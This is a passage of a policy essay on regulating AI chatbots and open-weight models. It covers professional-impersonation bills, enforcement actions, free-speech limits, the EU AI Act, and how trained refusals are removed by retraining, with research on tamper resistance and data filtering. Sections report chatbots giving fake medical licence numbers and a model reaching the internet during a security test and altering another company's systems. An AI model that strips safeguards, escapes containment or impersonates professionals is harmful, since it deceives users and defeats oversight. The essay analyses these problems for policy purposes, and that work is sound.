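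Most of this seems right, but the critic who imagined lawyers running automated searches for violations was probably too worried about the bill. The critic overlooked that a plaintiff could recover only actual damages. Neither a tenant who received correct advice nor a lawyer who typed in a pretend question has lost anything.

The Senate's technology committee approved the bill early in 2026, at the same meeting as S9051, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The Senate then replaced most of the text. The New York State Senate's amended *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) forbids an operator to "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious member of a covered profession in a way that would be unlawful for a human. Not knowing that a chatbot may not practise law is no defence. Users can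 no longer sue and only the attorney general can bring a case, although the bill's title still mentions liability for damages.

Under this version, a chatbot could tell the tenant that she does not have to leave on Monday, and explain why, as long as it did not pose as her lawyer. This is close to what Roberts had asked for, which was a law against false claims to hold a licence, false claims that a professional had reviewed an answer, and misleading use of professional titles.

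The amended text also excuses an operator when the impersonation results from a user "intentionally circumventing the terms of service or the safeguards". It is unclear how broadly this excuse applies. A company whose terms forbid medical characters could say that a user who types "pretend to be my doctor" has circumvented them. If courts agreed, a clause that few people read would defeat most complaints. If courts required something more deliberate, such as a trick to get past a filter, the excuse would help only companies that had built a filter.

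The New York State Senate still listed the bill as in committee in late November 2026, and the two-year session ends at the end of the year. Unless both houses pass it by then, Gonzalez will have to introduce it again.

### Five cases

A man who runs a private model on his laptop with system instructions that begin "You are my therapist" breaks no rule in Illinois. Nevada's law is worded differently and, read literally, could apply to him. He "operates" an AI system, which makes him an AI provider, and he has arguably programmed it for therapy and made it available to a person in Nevada, namely himself. A court is unlikely to read the law this way, because people ordinarily make things available to somebody else, and the official digest at the head of the bill describes the ban as one on "offering to users in this State".

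New York's S7263A keeps the first text's loose definition and could also bind the tenant, as someone who "owns, operates or deploys a chatbot used to interact with users", if "users" can include the operator herself. The bill was evidently written for hosted services, because it requires the notice that the chatbot is an AI to be at least as large as the largest other text "appearing on the website on which the chatbot is utilized", but her copy has no website. S9051B avoids this problem by defining a covered user as someone "who is not acting as an operator", and a similar line would fix the other two texts.

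The EU's exclusion covers deployers, but a hobbyist who builds an assistant around an open-weight model might come close to being a "provider". EU law counts as a provider someone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, and "putting into service" includes supply "for own use". This would rarely matter, since the Act's heavier duties on providers apply mostly to high-risk systems and large general-purpose models.

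Setting up a model for relatives is a harder case. Suppose a woman installs one on her widowed father's computer and instructs it to act as Dr Moss, a grief counsellor. Her father is not "the public", so the Illinois law does not apply to her, and the EU exclusion almost certainly covers her. If they live in Nevada, however, she has programmed a system for therapy and made it available to a person in the state. In New York, if S7263A becomes law, she would have deployed a chatbot that interacts with a user and knowingly let it pose as a fictitious psychologist.

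Read literally, S9051B applies even to a father who sets up a private model for his 15-year-old daughter. He "provides" a chatbot to a user and, unlike most companies, has actual knowledge that the user is a minor, so he could face a penalty of up to $25,000 if the model flatters her. An attorney general is very unlikely to bring such a case, or even hear of it, except perhaps through a former spouse in a custody dispute. But the law's wording contains no exception for families, and one would be easy to add.

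A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own computer for patients has much less room to argue that such limits do not apply to it. In Illinois, its therapists may not let the model hold therapeutic conversations with clients, and the clinic may offer therapy only if a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois Act's list of licensed professionals omits physicians, so it is unclear how these limits apply to psychiatrists. Nevada forbids mental-health clinicians to use AI in giving care directly to a patient, and licensing boards can discipline those who do. S7263A would allow the clinic's chatbot if it did not pose as a clinician. In the EU, the clinic is a deployer using the model professionally.

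The clinic's computer may be offline, just like the tenant's, but patients can complain, a nurse can report what she has seen, and staff can lose their licences. The second premise of the unenforceability argument, that outsiders cannot see a forbidden answer, depends much more on the user being alone with the model than on the computer being offline.

A start-up that rents servers, runs gpt-oss-120b on them and sells access is a provider like any other, and none of these laws exempts it because another company trained the model. If it sells the service under its own name in the EU, it is probably a provider under the EU Act too. The Act excludes many systems "released under free and open-source licences", but a paid service built on free weights is not released under such a licence. Moving abroad would not change the start-up's legal position much. New York can act against people "within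 or outside the state" when the user is in New York, and the EU Act covers foreign firms whose output people use in the Union. But it may be hard to collect a fine from a company in a country that ignores the order.

The most awkward case is an app that is sold with a model inside it, runs on the buyer's phone and never contacts the seller. The wording of Nevada's law and S9051B fits this case well, because the seller makes a system available and provides a chatbot. In Illinois, the seller might argue that it sells a product, not a service. But the Act also forbids advertising therapy, and the description an app needs in the app store might count as advertising.

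S7263A might not cover the seller. After the sale, the buyer runs the app on her own phone, so she may be the one who "operates" the chatbot. Since most app makers license their software to buyers, the seller could claim the bill's exemption for "third-party developers that license their chatbot technology to an operator". If the app presented itself as a lawyer, its only operator would then be the buyer it misled. A court could avoid this result by holding that the seller "deploys" the chatbot or still "owns" it, but the bill defines neither word.

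When a seller offers an AI app, detection is much easier than interpretation. An investigator can buy the app and test it without seeing anyone's conversations, since unaltered copies behave much alike. The remedy is the weak point, because a seller who corrects the app cannot correct copies that stay offline.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have relied mostly on laws that predate chatbots. Lopopolo's July 2026 survey describes a Texas investigation and a Pennsylvania lawsuit, both under such laws, and mentions no fine or suit under the Illinois or Nevada therapy laws. The Texas attorney general demanded records from Meta and Character.AI, a site where users talk to customisable characters, to see whether they had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental-health tools.

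The Pennsylvania Department of State went further in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, which asks a court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine without a licence. Lopopolo reports that a state investigator posing as a patient met a character called Emilie. Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania, gave a licence number that the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, the department does not have to show that anyone was hurt. The company had until 1 September to respond.

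The suit did not immediately change the rest of the industry. A month later White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported a similar test by the news organisation Spotlight PA, which had listed ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when the reporter asked for one. One pending case without a penalty is a weak deterrent, so the test provides little evidence of what a fine would do. It does confirm that anyone with an account can find violations. In some of the tests, however, the reporter had to write a description that would produce a doctor, and under New York's amended bill the company might reply that the user had circumvented its terms.

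The largest action came on 14 October 2026, when eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer-protection laws, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users and wants state policies that apply to the whole industry. Suits like these can be expensive. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers and social media.

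Consumer-protection law governs how businesses treat their customers, so it does not apply to the tenant's private model either. But the suits weaken another argument against output rules, that a vague statute such as Illinois' leaves ChatGPT free to say anything. A state that cannot prove ChatGPT offers therapy may still be able to prove that OpenAI deceived people about ChatGPT's safety.

The therapy laws have had some effect even though no fine has been reported, because the therapy app Ash withdrew from Illinois. In a notice quoted in Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025), Ash told new users they were blocked because the state was still "figuring out" its policy on such services. But Ash was an obvious target, and ChatGPT remained available there. Fortune (2025) reported that app developers, policymakers and mental-health advocates all thought the patchwork of state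 laws was too weak to protect users or hold the makers of harmful products accountable.

### Whether the right company is liable

Roberts thinks S7263's exemption for outside developers, which the amended text keeps, puts liability on the wrong firm. The developer often controls the model's training, safety layers and core behaviour, while the firm serving users may have done little more than add a name and a logo. His example of what the exemption covers, ChatGPT, is only partly right, since OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and would be its operator. The exemption would help OpenAI when another company builds a product on its models.

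For impersonation, the firm that runs the service for users usually seems the right one to hold liable. It decides whether to offer a character called Emilie, writes or approves her instructions, and can filter the word "licence". A developer that published the model's weights a year earlier may not know that the character exists.

Roberts' criticism is stronger for faults that lie in the model. If a model tends to invent a licence number when asked for one, its developer could fix the fault once through training, whereas a hundred small firms would each have to build and test a filter. These firms would also have little protection against the cost of a lawsuit. A company that buys access to a model may be able to negotiate a promise of compensation from the developer, but one that downloads free weights generally cannot, because open licences typically disclaim all warranties.

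Nevada's law has no such exemption. It binds anyone who "provides" an AI system, which might include a volunteer who retrained an open-weight model as a therapist and posted it for download. The original model's developer would still not be liable, since it did not program the model specifically for therapy.

### Whether advice is protected speech

In March 2026, Roberts also warned that the first version of S7263 would invite challenges under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The risk grew less than three weeks later, when the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*.

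Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to treat minors with conversion therapy, which aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in the state who treats clients only by talking with them, challenged the law. The lower courts upheld it, reasoning that it regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally (*The First Amendment in Therapy*, Syracuse Law Review). The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, holding that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech by viewpoint. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). The Court did not apply this test itself but sent the case back for the lower courts to do so (Howe, *Supreme Court sides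 with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, 2026).

There are good reasons to read the decision in Chiles v. Salazar narrowly. Mauler and Osorio (2026), in *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, welcomed it but stressed that the majority called the question "a narrow one". CHLPI (2026), a health-law centre at Harvard, says the Court distinguished Colorado's law from ordinary licensing and malpractice laws. Two justices in the majority, Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law neutral between viewpoints would raise a harder question (Bloomberg Government, *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling*, 2026).

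Illinois' therapy law is neutral in this sense. Colorado restricted what Chiles could say as a licensed therapist, whereas Illinois requires that a licensed human, rather than Ash, conduct the therapy, whatever that person's opinions. But after *Chiles*, Illinois can no longer use the easiest defence, that talk therapy is conduct and so hardly involves speech. The state would have to argue that it is regulating who may offer a service. It could well succeed, but the Court has not said how far that argument applies when the service consists entirely of words.

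New York's original bill would have been harder to defend. It banned answers based on their content, so the same chatbot could explain a recipe but not an eviction notice, and laws that target content are presumptively unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Doctors Can’t Be Made to Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door* argues that, after *Chiles*, a state can no longer forbid a physician to recommend a treatment that departs from the prevailing view. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, warned that the ruling could undermine states' authority over medical care. Neither was discussing advice from an unlicensed machine, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot's answer is anybody's protected speech. If it is, the private user perhaps has the strongest claim, because a rule against her would restrict what she may read at home.

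The amended S7263 is less open to legal challenge, because states have long punished people who falsely claim to be doctors or lawyers. The bill covers only impersonation that would be unlawful for a human. An actor who plays a doctor breaks no law, so the bill should not affect role-play sites whose users know they are reading fiction. S9051B may be more vulnerable, because it restricts opinions and flattery as well as lies. A policy analyst, Justine Gluck, told Levy that parts of it are so broad or undefined that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

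Free speech concerns have already stopped a much milder New York rule, through a veto rather than a court ruling. On 20 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies display a warning that their systems' output "may be inaccurate". ChatGPT already shows one. The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously, but *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it and warned of constitutional violations. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied on it. Hochul objected that the bill covered every generative system regardless of context, including those used for artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. She had signed S9051B less than a month earlier, so she evidently does not think the First Amendment bars all rules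 on AI output.

S7263A also requires a notice, in type at least as large as any other text on the website. The requirement covers only chatbots, and the notice states only that the user is talking to an AI, which is harder to dispute than a warning about accuracy. A governor who found the other notice too inflexible might still object to the required type size.

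## Regulating those who make and distribute open-weight models

Laws on AI services do not cover the tenant's private model. If that gap is too dangerous for some models, such as one that could help someone make a pathogen, the law has to act by the day of release, while the developer still controls every copy of the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that current governance frameworks are not equipped to deal with the risks that follow a release.

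While a company still holds a model's weights, a government can restrict who uses the model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all its customers worldwide.

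### Duties on developers

A duty to test a model before release is fairly easy to enforce, at least against a company with an office in the country. Deciding what to test is harder. Users can alter an open-weight model, so a test of the original reveals little about what people will be running a month later. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to alter their own models as an attacker would and test the results. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported retraining it in this way before release.

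The US government's voluntary review of advanced models apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this exclusion makes no sense. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, and MacCarthy thinks the company should still have to test it as thoroughly as a closed model.

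Developers can also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. Even a wait that short could catch some faults, since OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It would not reveal what happens when users alter the weights, because nobody outside the company can alter them before they are released.

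Requiring developers to keep safeguards working after release amounts to a ban on openly releasing the most advanced models. As Nobel and colleagues point out, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required certifications and monitoring that developers of such models could not provide if they released the weights. They blame such proposals on the habit of treating openness as all or nothing, which makes a ban look like an ordinary policy option. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) instead favors controlling specific capabilities that tests have demonstrated, such as reliably writing attacks on critical software flaws, and leaving the rest of the model unrestricted.

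De Gregorio similarly worries that a duty of "reasonable care" weighs more heavily on open-weight developers, who can neither see nor control what users do. He suggests a safe harbour from liability for those who test properly and publish what they find. This could work for grave harms that a test can reveal, but it suits bad legal advice much less well. OpenAI earns nothing when the tenant runs gpt-oss at home, and liability for every wrong answer about eviction would give it a strong reason to stop releasing such models.

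### How the EU treats open models

The EU AI Act exempts some open models from requirements that apply to closed ones. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, explain that free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which include the largest models and any others that the EU's AI Office designates.

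To qualify as free and open-source, a downloadable model must have a licence that lets people use, change and pass it on, and its developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, which may well disqualify it. De Gregorio finds the exemption ambiguous. He argues that most open-weight models fall outside it if "open-source" requires publishing the training data, and that some powerful models may escape scrutiny if it does not. The second worry seems overstated, because a model with systemic risk loses the exemption on either reading.

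None of these duties would stop a private model from advising the tenant, and some of the further commitments for the largest models are designed for developers who still control their models. De Gregorio notes that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice included commitments to strongly protect unreleased weights and to monitor models after release. Neither measure reduces the risk much once the public has the weights.

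The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. To see how people were responding, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected every public page they could from Hugging Face a month later. Of more than 4.2 million descriptive pages, called cards, 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Among model cards alone, about one in 2,000 did. Most mentions were a sentence or two in which the owner claimed to comply or told users that they were responsible for complying. Users alleged a violation in fifteen discussions, but one user had opened ten of these, and other people reported that user as spam in three of them.

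This is weak evidence of disobedience, because a developer can comply without naming the Act, the search covered only English, and many of the models are probably small adaptations whose makers owe little or nothing under the Act. But it suggests that a regulator who relied on model cards would learn almost nothing. The exemption also depends on the licence, and an earlier study that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite found that only 37.8% of models on the site declared one in machine-readable form.

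The Act has had at least one visible effect. A discussion on Hugging Face announced the retirement of two versions of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. Anyone who had already downloaded them could keep using them.

### How long trained refusals last

Suppose that New York required developers to train their models to refuse to give personal legal advice. Someone would soon remove the refusal cheaply. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of retraining (small adjustments to its weights), the work may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to pay, because everyone else can download the altered copy.

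10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face that people had modified to remove refusals, along with 8,164 compressed versions. The models dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. People published about 89 new ones a month until late 2025, when a new tool automated the removal, and about 338 a month afterwards.

An earlier count, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 altered models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million downloads in all. A few models account for much of the total, with each of the ten most popular downloaded more than 2.5 million times. One person may also download a model many times.

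These figures do not show how people use the models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an altered model. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots, whose users may simply dislike refusals. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in altered models and coincided with easier installation. If convenience drives use, training a model to refuse may still stop people who would not bother to look for another copy, though it does not stop those who look for one.

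Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, they adjust a finished model so that later retraining restores the forbidden behaviour slowly or not at all. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Papers proposing these defences often report that they withstand hostile retraining on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences hold for only several hundred retraining steps when other researchers test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

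### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each small enough to run on a good laptop. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Before training, the researchers searched the text for terms connected with biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main collection. For the last stage of training, a less strict version used a classifier to restore harmless documents that the search had flagged. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

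O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models a multiple-choice biology test as a harmless stand-in for testing knowledge of weapons. The filtered models did badly on it but did no worse on unrelated subjects. They resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as long as earlier defences had lasted.

This is one of the strongest results for any safeguard in the weights, but it has clear limits. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 per cent of the original training text, so a determined group could use more. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts into the question, the filtered models could use them. Circuit breaking reduced this weakness, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. They also deliberately kept the models weak, training them only until they could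 answer half of the test questions, where guessing would get a quarter right.

Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. On the evidence so far, they think its effects last when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering, but not when the target is a very specialised topic or a simple tendency, such as using toxic language.

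Eviction law would be a poor candidate for filtering out of training data. Few users need detailed virology, and most of it is in specialised documents, whereas landlords, leases and court notices appear in newspapers, novels and family emails. If a filter for biological threats removed 8% of the documents, one broad enough for law or medicine would presumably remove far more. The model might then struggle to summarise a news story about a rent strike or understand why a character in a novel fears a letter from the landlord.

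The rules also permit some uses of the same knowledge. A lawyer might want the model to check a draft, and a chatbot is usually allowed to explain the law in general terms. Whether an answer counts as advice depends on who is asking and about what, and neither is known when a filter sorts documents before training. Casper and colleagues raise a similar problem for computer security, where defenders need much of what attackers know.

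A model with no legal knowledge could still help the tenant if she pasted in the statute. New York's eviction rules are public and fairly short, so supplying documents, the weakness O'Brien and colleagues found, would be the normal way to use the model. Reliable instructions for a biological weapon are much harder to find, and a novice may be unable to tell good ones from bad. Even for such weapons, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much a shortage of suitable text would hinder an attacker.

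### DeepSeek's app and its weights

China limits what AI may say about politics, and its open-weight models show what happens to such limits after release. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek offers its R1 model as an app and also publishes the weights. Wired's *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025) compared the app with a copy on another company's servers and a version on one of the magazine's computers.

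When a user of DeepSeek's app asked how the authorities treat Chinese journalists, R1 began a long answer, which said that the authorities had detained some. An output filter then replaced the answer with a brief message. People could avoid the filter by running the weights outside the app. But DeepSeek had also trained part of the limit into the model, so versions outside the app still leaned towards the Chinese government's view on some subjects.

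The limits trained into R1 did not last long either. Within a month of the model's release, the American search company Perplexity retrained it and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that its version answered more than 1,000 sensitive questions with little evasion and did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. Rager, Wendler and colleagues later tested a smaller version of R1 1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). At full precision it still answered sensitive questions, but a compressed copy gave refusals in line with Communist Party positions. People often run compressed copies at home, so the old limits may survive by accident for the users who are hardest to regulate.

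A person who downloads the original R1 also gets its slant and may never notice it. But a tenant whose model refused to discuss evictions would notice at once and have a reason to look for another copy.

### Hosts and archives

If developers cannot make safeguards last, the law could instead regulate the sites that distribute altered models. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires a host that learns of illegal content to act promptly or risk liability for it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects sites from civil suits over what their users post, though not from federal criminal law. It is unclear how either law applies to a file of weights, which contains no forbidden advice or images but can produce them when somebody runs it.

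Most hosts also have rules of their own, but makers still advertise image models for uses that those rules prohibit or restrict. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 such models on eight sites. The total includes some lawful material, because the researchers took their definition of harm from the sites' rules. About 76% of the models were for sexual or nude images, and 38% were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property, with some in both groups. Of the total, 1,105 involved minors in sexual contexts. The researchers used software to label the models, and about 88% of its labels were correct in a check of 500 models.

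Wang and colleagues identified 7,372 accounts behind these models. About 95% of the models were small add-ons to someone else's image model, so a duty on the original model's developer would miss most of the people who had adapted it for harmful purposes.

Copies spread quickly. Sites had mirrored about 41% of the models from one another, and about 12% remained available after their original hosts had banned them. On 23 April 2025 Civitai, the largest of the hosts, tightened its content rules. The next day, many models from Civitai appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

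This seems to count against removal, but the study cannot show how often removal fails, because Wang and colleagues could collect only models that were still online somewhere. Their figures leave out any model that disappeared completely after a ban and do not measure how many people gave up when a model was no longer on the site they normally used.

The archive is also vulnerable because it mostly keeps links, and the files themselves are stored mainly on Hugging Face, a company subject to American and European law. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files there to just 424 accounts. 10a Labs found a similar concentration among compressed text models, with three accounts having published 52% of the copies without refusals. One of the three, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

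10a Labs stresses that copies on other accounts and sites survive such removals. Even so, a host that acted against a few hundred accounts would make altered models considerably harder to find. The host would first have to recognise them, but four-fifths of the archive's storage pages have a missing or empty description. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the altered text models as not suitable for all audiences, and marked models remain available. Software could look for known files, as photo services do for known abuse images, though an uploader could evade a simple match by changing the file slightly.

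### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3 made the release of open weights a trade issue. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open-weight model so far. On 22 July 2026, before the weights came out, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, which names parties that American firms often need a licence to supply.

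Stout published his essay against such measures the next day. In part of it, he answers Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had argued that open weights discourage investment in better models and would end in "full AI communism". Stout replies that if customers still want the best models, they will pay for them, and if they don't, that is ordinary competition. He also thinks a ban would protect a few American companies and deprive everyone else of cheap defensive tools, such as local models that detect phishing.

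Gomes's legal points are more relevant to whether a government could stop people from getting the weights. The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to Moonshot, but it does not stop anyone in the United States from downloading Moonshot's model. Export rules generally do not cover freely published software. He points out that even the broad export rule of January 2025, which controlled some closed weights, did not cover published ones.

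The president also has emergency powers over foreign trade under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Act exempts informational materials. Stout expects this exemption to be an obstacle to banning a free model file. Courts relied on it in 2020 when they blocked parts of the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The Act dates from 1977, and weights are an unusual kind of information because people run them and rarely read them. Still, a court that applied the exemption to short videos might well apply it to weights.

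These are good objections to the tools Bessent had in mind, but they do not rule out a new statute. Congress passed one for TikTok in 2024 that bound app stores and hosting companies, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. But the Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, and a model run on a private computer sends no data to its maker. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful. She notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, works through the government's own purchasing.

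The administration has not yet gone as far as it threatened. In September Sharma wrote that it was reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. By mid-October it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). A rule against Chinese models alone would miss most altered models, since 10a Labs traced 57% of them to Western originals and 38% to Chinese ones.

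MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants to ban any that fail a safety assessment. He rejects the argument that only law-abiding people would obey such a ban. People need somewhere to download a model, and often servers to run it on, and a US ban can apply to Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Copies would still circulate illegally, but most companies and ordinary users would not look for them. He compares the ban to laws against copyright infringement and child pornography, which governments keep although some people break them.

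His argument works best for very large models. According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, nearly a hundred times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Almost anyone who wants to run it has to rent servers, so a rule for cloud companies would affect nearly all of its users. The models that people run at home are much smaller. 10a Labs found that 41% of the altered models on Hugging Face had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops. For those models, the law can restrict only the download, because owners can then run them without anyone's permission.

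Stout concedes that export controls can "buy time", and so does Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, which argues against restricting American open-weight releases. Both are mainly discussing controls on technology such as chips, but an example with invented numbers shows why time could matter for weights too. Suppose that criminals would use a new model for 100 attacks a month, and that two years from now better defences will make it useless to them. If the developer releases it today, criminals carry out 2,400 attacks. A six-month delay cuts this to 1,800. If a ban on hosting then makes the model so inconvenient that only 40% of those attacks go ahead, the total is 720. The benefit of delay depends on defenders using the extra six months. If they start work only when they see the model, the same attacks happen later.

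Stout proposes instead to "police the API", the connection through which customers send requests to a hosted model. The company that runs the service can see suspicious accounts and payments long before a regulator can. This is a sensible response to the conduct Kratsios alleged, because Moonshot would have had to query Fable on Anthropic's service. Policing the API would not restrict what K3 generates for people who have the weights.

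China's government is best placed to stop Moonshot from publishing. According to Sharma, Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese laboratories' most advanced models. If it imposed them, Americans could lose access to the next Kimi model without any action by Congress, though they would keep K3.

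## Regulating harmful use of the output

Many people who oppose restrictions on open-weight models would leave the weights unregulated and punish anyone who uses a model to harm someone else. They think the law should apply to a text only once the user sends it to a victim, publishes it, files it in court or sells it as advice.

Most of the laws needed to regulate harmful use of a model's output are old. Fraud requires one person to deceive another. A false statement about someone becomes defamation only when somebody communicates it to a third person, so a man whose private model generates false claims about his neighbour has not defamed her unless he repeats them to someone else. Unlicensed practice and malpractice, which is careless work by a professional, both normally involve a client or patient. Prosecutors and plaintiffs can usually win these cases without showing which tool the defendant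 used.

### The case for regulating use

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is an early statement of this position. Howard compared a model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argued that the only way to be sure nobody misuses a model is to stop people from using it directly, which he feared would concentrate power in the few companies with full access. He preferred ordinary liability ("If someone does something bad, then they get in trouble"), under which responsibility falls on the person who misuses a general-purpose tool, not on its maker.

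Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do no harm until somebody uses them. But the same is true of explosives, and governments license the people who make them. His practical argument is better. In a 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), he says that if creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. He does support some rules that apply before harm occurs, including rules for high-risk applications such as healthcare and a requirement that people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

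The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a similar argument. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the firm, Perault (2025) points out that someone who attacks a person with a hammer is liable for the attack, yet no special law dictates how to make hammers. He thinks existing laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade cover most harmful uses of AI, and that prosecutors may need technical training more than new statutes. The firm has money at stake because it invests in start-ups, whose interests Perault defends under the name "Little Tech", and it led a funding round for Character.AI in 2023. That is a reason to check whether existing laws cover as much as he suggests, though it doesn't make the hammer argument wrong.

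The slogan has spread beyond investors. In 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran an essay called *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that nobody can test a model in advance with every tool and in every setting, so regulators should evaluate AI continuously in the real world, much as they govern driving or medicine. Continuous evaluation would be hard to apply to the tenant's private model, but punishing people after they harm someone requires no access to their computers.

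Dries Buytaert, who founded the free web-publishing software Drupal, agrees that users should answer for deliberate misuse of a model. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he notes that the Drupal project is not responsible merely because someone runs a fraudulent website on its code. But he also wants developers, distributors and the companies that build products to have duties, each for the decisions it controls. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point.

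### Regulating companies instead

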